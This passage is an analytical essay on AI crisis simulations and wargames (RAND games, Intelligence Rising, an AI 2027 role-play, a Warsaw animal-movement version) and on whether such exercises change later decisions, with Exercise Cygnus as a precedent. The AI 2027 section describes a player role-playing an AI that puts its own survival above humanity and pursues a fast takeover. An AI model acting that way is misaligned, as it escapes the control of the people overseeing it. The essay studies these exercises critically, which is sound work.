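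Smith and colleagues think American policy on human-level AI is more likely to develop through crises than through laws passed in advance. If they are right, an exercise could be valuable even if it doesn't change any budget. An official who has debated who was behind a simulated attack may ask better questions during a real one. Researchers could test this by giving a new simulated crisis to officials who had done an exercise before and to similar officials who hadn't, then comparing their decisions.

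RAND's programme of AI crisis exercises completed 52 runs of nine scenarios in its first year, with more than 1,400 player-hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. At two hours a run, that is about 700 places, or 13 to 14 per run. Player-hours measure exposure, as visits to the *AI 2027* website do. They are a better measure than visits, because someone who has spent two hours defending a decision has probably thought harder than someone who opened a web page, but they don't show what participants did afterwards.

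The largest set of exercises concerns the economy. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma and three RAND colleagues, 2026) brings together 26 games from April 2025 to May 2026 about an economic crisis and about the roles of business and civil society. The players came from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, they warned that human-level AI could displace whole categories of workers too quickly for existing safety nets to cope. Their agreement is less impressive because they were responding to scenarios in which AI causes severe economic disruption.

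*Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* draws on some of RAND's games, along with interviews and published research, to recommend actions that companies and civil society groups can take under existing law. This makes it easier for participants to act, because they don't have to wait for a government. But a company has to adopt a recommendation before it counts as a decision change.

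An exercise may also leave players' existing priorities unchanged. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion effort to build human-level AI within a year, while an American company claims to have built it already. Players' recommendations depended on whether they worried more about safety or about falling behind China. Readers of *AI 2027* split in much the same way.

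### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build advanced AI, has been running longer. Teams play governments and technology companies, usually American and Chinese. Each turn, they choose up to two policy actions and what AI research to pursue. They can keep some of these choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players included staff of AI companies (four games), insurers (two), and think tanks and other non-profit groups (seven), as well as many students. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are often already worried about AI.

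In the games, technology companies tended to stress safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. The losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players stole model weights or research secrets in almost every game.

The project's designers divided the players into competing teams and gave them a technology to compete for, so the frequent races are evidence about how people behave under those rules. Real companies and governments may behave similarly, but the games can't establish that. Axios was therefore wrong to write in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition.

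The findings come from three facilitators' recollections, sorted into themes in a structured session. The facilitators also designed the game and co-wrote the paper, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledged these limits.

They also reported that running the games had made them much more worried that a race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China "winning" if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. The project's best-documented changes of mind are therefore those of the people who ran it. Together they had spent almost 200 hours on the games, while most players spent an afternoon. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say a separate evaluation of the players is forthcoming, but it does not seem to have been published.

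A follow-up would be fairly easy, because 38 of the games were for groups that already existed. Someone could ask the two insurers whether they had changed what their policies cover. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a crisis simulation held alongside a conference in Washington. Following up on an event like that would be harder, because participants often return to many different employers, where each may be the only person who attended.

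### Playing through AI 2027

Participants in the AI Futures Project's exercise role-play within the scenario of *AI 2027*. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session with about a dozen players. One played the American president, another the president's chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months of the scenario.

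Adler played the AI. He rolled dice to determine its values and got a system that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. He then had to spend the rest of the afternoon working out how such a system could succeed, which is an unusual perspective for someone who worries about misaligned AI.

Adler clearly states in the title of his article that his beliefs changed. But he already thought nobody knew how to make AI systems behave as intended, and people whose beliefs don't change after an exercise are less likely to write about it.

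Players could choose what their characters did, but AI's abilities advanced at the pace set out in *AI 2027*. An exercise like this can teach someone what she might do if AI improved that quickly, but not whether it will. In the experiments by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, people who merely imagined being arrested came to think it more probable. Someone who has spent hours acting out a fast takeover could make the same mistake.

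### What participants say

Researchers have occasionally surveyed players. In December 2024 HvA, the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, ran a three-hour game about the AI race for 30 students and staff, with roles that included an environmental activist and an investigative journalist. Across several events, HvA collected 28 questionnaires about how people played, what they learned and whether such games would be useful in teaching. Those questions are reasonable for a university developing a teaching method, but they measure only learning during the events, not what players did afterwards.

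*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard that measured beliefs before and after a public event about AI risk, which was not a crisis exercise. Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. There was no comparison group, and attendees may have felt that a higher answer was expected after the event.

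Even if the rise was real, it would justify very few new decisions. Under the cost-loss rule, it matters only for a precaution whose threshold lies between 50.5% and 56.9%, meaning it would cost more than half of the loss it prevents. Cheaper precautions were already worth taking before the exercise. It would have been more useful to ask participants what they planned to do, and then ask six months later whether they had done it.

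### An exercise for the animal movement

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play a version of the *AI 2027* exercise adapted to their field. The organizers had first run the original unchanged to learn how it worked, then written a new scenario about animals and tried it at another event. The Warsaw game lasted three hours and had four rounds. Players represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, advocates, funders and the media.

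The story begins in January 2029, when China introduces an AI-run system for farming caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. Advocates launch large campaigns against it there, but the campaigns have little effect on consumers because the chicken is cheap and plentiful. Vegan employees at an AI company strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike works until the company builds human-level AI and no longer needs the employees. As the risk of war grows, governments care more about food supplies than animal welfare.

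These results bear on choices that animal groups face, such as whether to pay for a public campaign or negotiate welfare standards with the companies that build farming systems. *AI 2027* would hardly have raised that question. But the players still ended up with a confrontation between the United States and China, and the organizers later wished they had required players to devote more of their actions to animals.

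The exercise suited the field as a whole but no single organization in it. One player felt that the animal groups had arrived without a proper strategy, and thought the games would be more useful once they had one to test. If a group brings next year's budget, it can see which campaigns fail in the game and decide whether to move the money. Without a plan, it can only leave with a general sense that its usual methods may stop working.

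Some players reported such a change. One came away thinking that time to influence the future for animals was running out. The organizers suggested preparing for sudden donations from newly rich AI employees and for campaigns built around food security. They published these ideas and materials for running the game again, but no examples of groups that had since changed their plans.

The table compares what is known about these exercises.

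| Exercise | Who took part | What was recorded | What is known to have followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Europe, three sessions | 15–20 senior officials in each | Issues and priorities | Recommendations |
| RAND, rogue agents, four runs | 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts | Notes on the discussion | Recommendations and plans for more runs |
| RAND, economy and civil society, 26 games | People from government, business and civil society | Issues, capabilities and recommendations | Recommendations |
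| Intelligence Rising, 43 games | Mostly people in AI or training for it | Facilitators' recollections | Changes in the facilitators' views |
| *AI 2027* session | About a dozen people, including Adler | Adler's own account | A change in Adler's thinking |
| Animal movement, Warsaw | 19 leaders | Events in the game and players' reflections | Suggested strategies |

The last column lists no new budget, rule or contract. Perhaps there were none, or perhaps some participants acted and nobody asked them about it.

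### What happened after Exercise Cygnus

Pandemic exercises have a longer record than AI ones. In October 2016, about 950 people from British government departments, the health service and local emergency groups took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and set out 22 detailed lessons.

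The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, examined what became of the exercise's 22 lessons. Early in 2017 a committee chaired by the prime minister discussed pandemic readiness, and the government set up a board to oversee the work. But the government then moved staff to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, and from late 2018 the board did not meet for about a year. When Covid-19 arrived, the government had finished acting on only eight of them.

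Some of the work did prove useful. Through rehearsal and planning, officials had drafted an emergency law for an influenza pandemic, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. Parliament might have needed longer without that draft.

Implementing all 22 lessons would not have been enough, because Cygnus was about influenza. The Inquiry concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Earlier in 2016, a smaller exercise called Alice had dealt with a coronavirus, MERS, and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing that were much closer to what the government needed to know in 2020. A country that rehearses only for criminals using a chatbot could be similarly unprepared for an AI system that acts on its own.

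Cygnus is a reason to doubt that rehearsal reliably leads to preparation. The British government ran it, the participants had real responsibilities, and a board oversaw the follow-up. An outside group that rehearses an AI crisis usually has none of these advantages. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an AI company rehearsing a public revolt, and such a company can at least order its own staff to act on the results. However, Cygnus is well known because a pandemic followed and an inquiry examined what had gone wrong. Exercises whose lessons prevented a disaster would attract much less attention, so Cygnus's record may be worse than average.

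An exercise is more likely to change what participants do afterwards when someone is already waiting for the results. In June 2024 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, held the federal government's first exercise on an attack against an AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that it took place at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. More than 50 experts attended, according to SecurityWeek, and CISA said it would put the lessons into guidance on handling such incidents. It published the guidance as a playbook in January 2025. CISA was already planning the guidance, so the exercise didn't prompt it, but may have improved the contents. Companies can choose whether to follow the playbook.

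Participants who control spending could do more after an exercise. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes members of the US House of Representatives deciding how to respond to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. Their later votes on cybersecurity spending will be public. But members who join such a game probably care about the subject already, so comparing them with the rest of Congress would exaggerate the game's effect.

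### Making follow-up more likely

Exercises can be worthwhile even if they rarely change anything, because they are cheap. Suppose a session costs $20,000, including the participants' time, and has a 1% chance of persuading an energy ministry to install manual backup controls that it would otherwise have rejected. With the earlier figures and a 5% chance of an attack, the controls save an expected $25 million and cost $5 million. A 1% chance of that $20 million net gain is worth $200,000, ten times the cost of the session. However, the 1% is invented, and nobody running AI exercises has published the data needed to estimate the real figure.

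RAND could begin to collect such data at little cost. Its two-hour American sessions take at most 16 people each. If 32 suitable officials wanted to attend, organizers could admit 16 at random and contact all 32 six months later. They would ask whether each official had requested money, changed a plan or set a threshold since the session, and ask to see the relevant document. One session would be too small to show much, but 20 would give two groups of 320 people.

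To make it harder for governments to forget what they learn from exercises, the Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It said the government should publish its findings within three months of each exercise and, within six months, a plan that gives each action a deadline and someone responsible for it. Organizers of AI exercises can't impose this on a ministry, but they could ask for it before agreeing to run a session. After RAND Europe's session in Germany, for example, such a plan could name the agency that will assess how exposed the electricity grid is to AI-enabled attacks and the month it has to finish.
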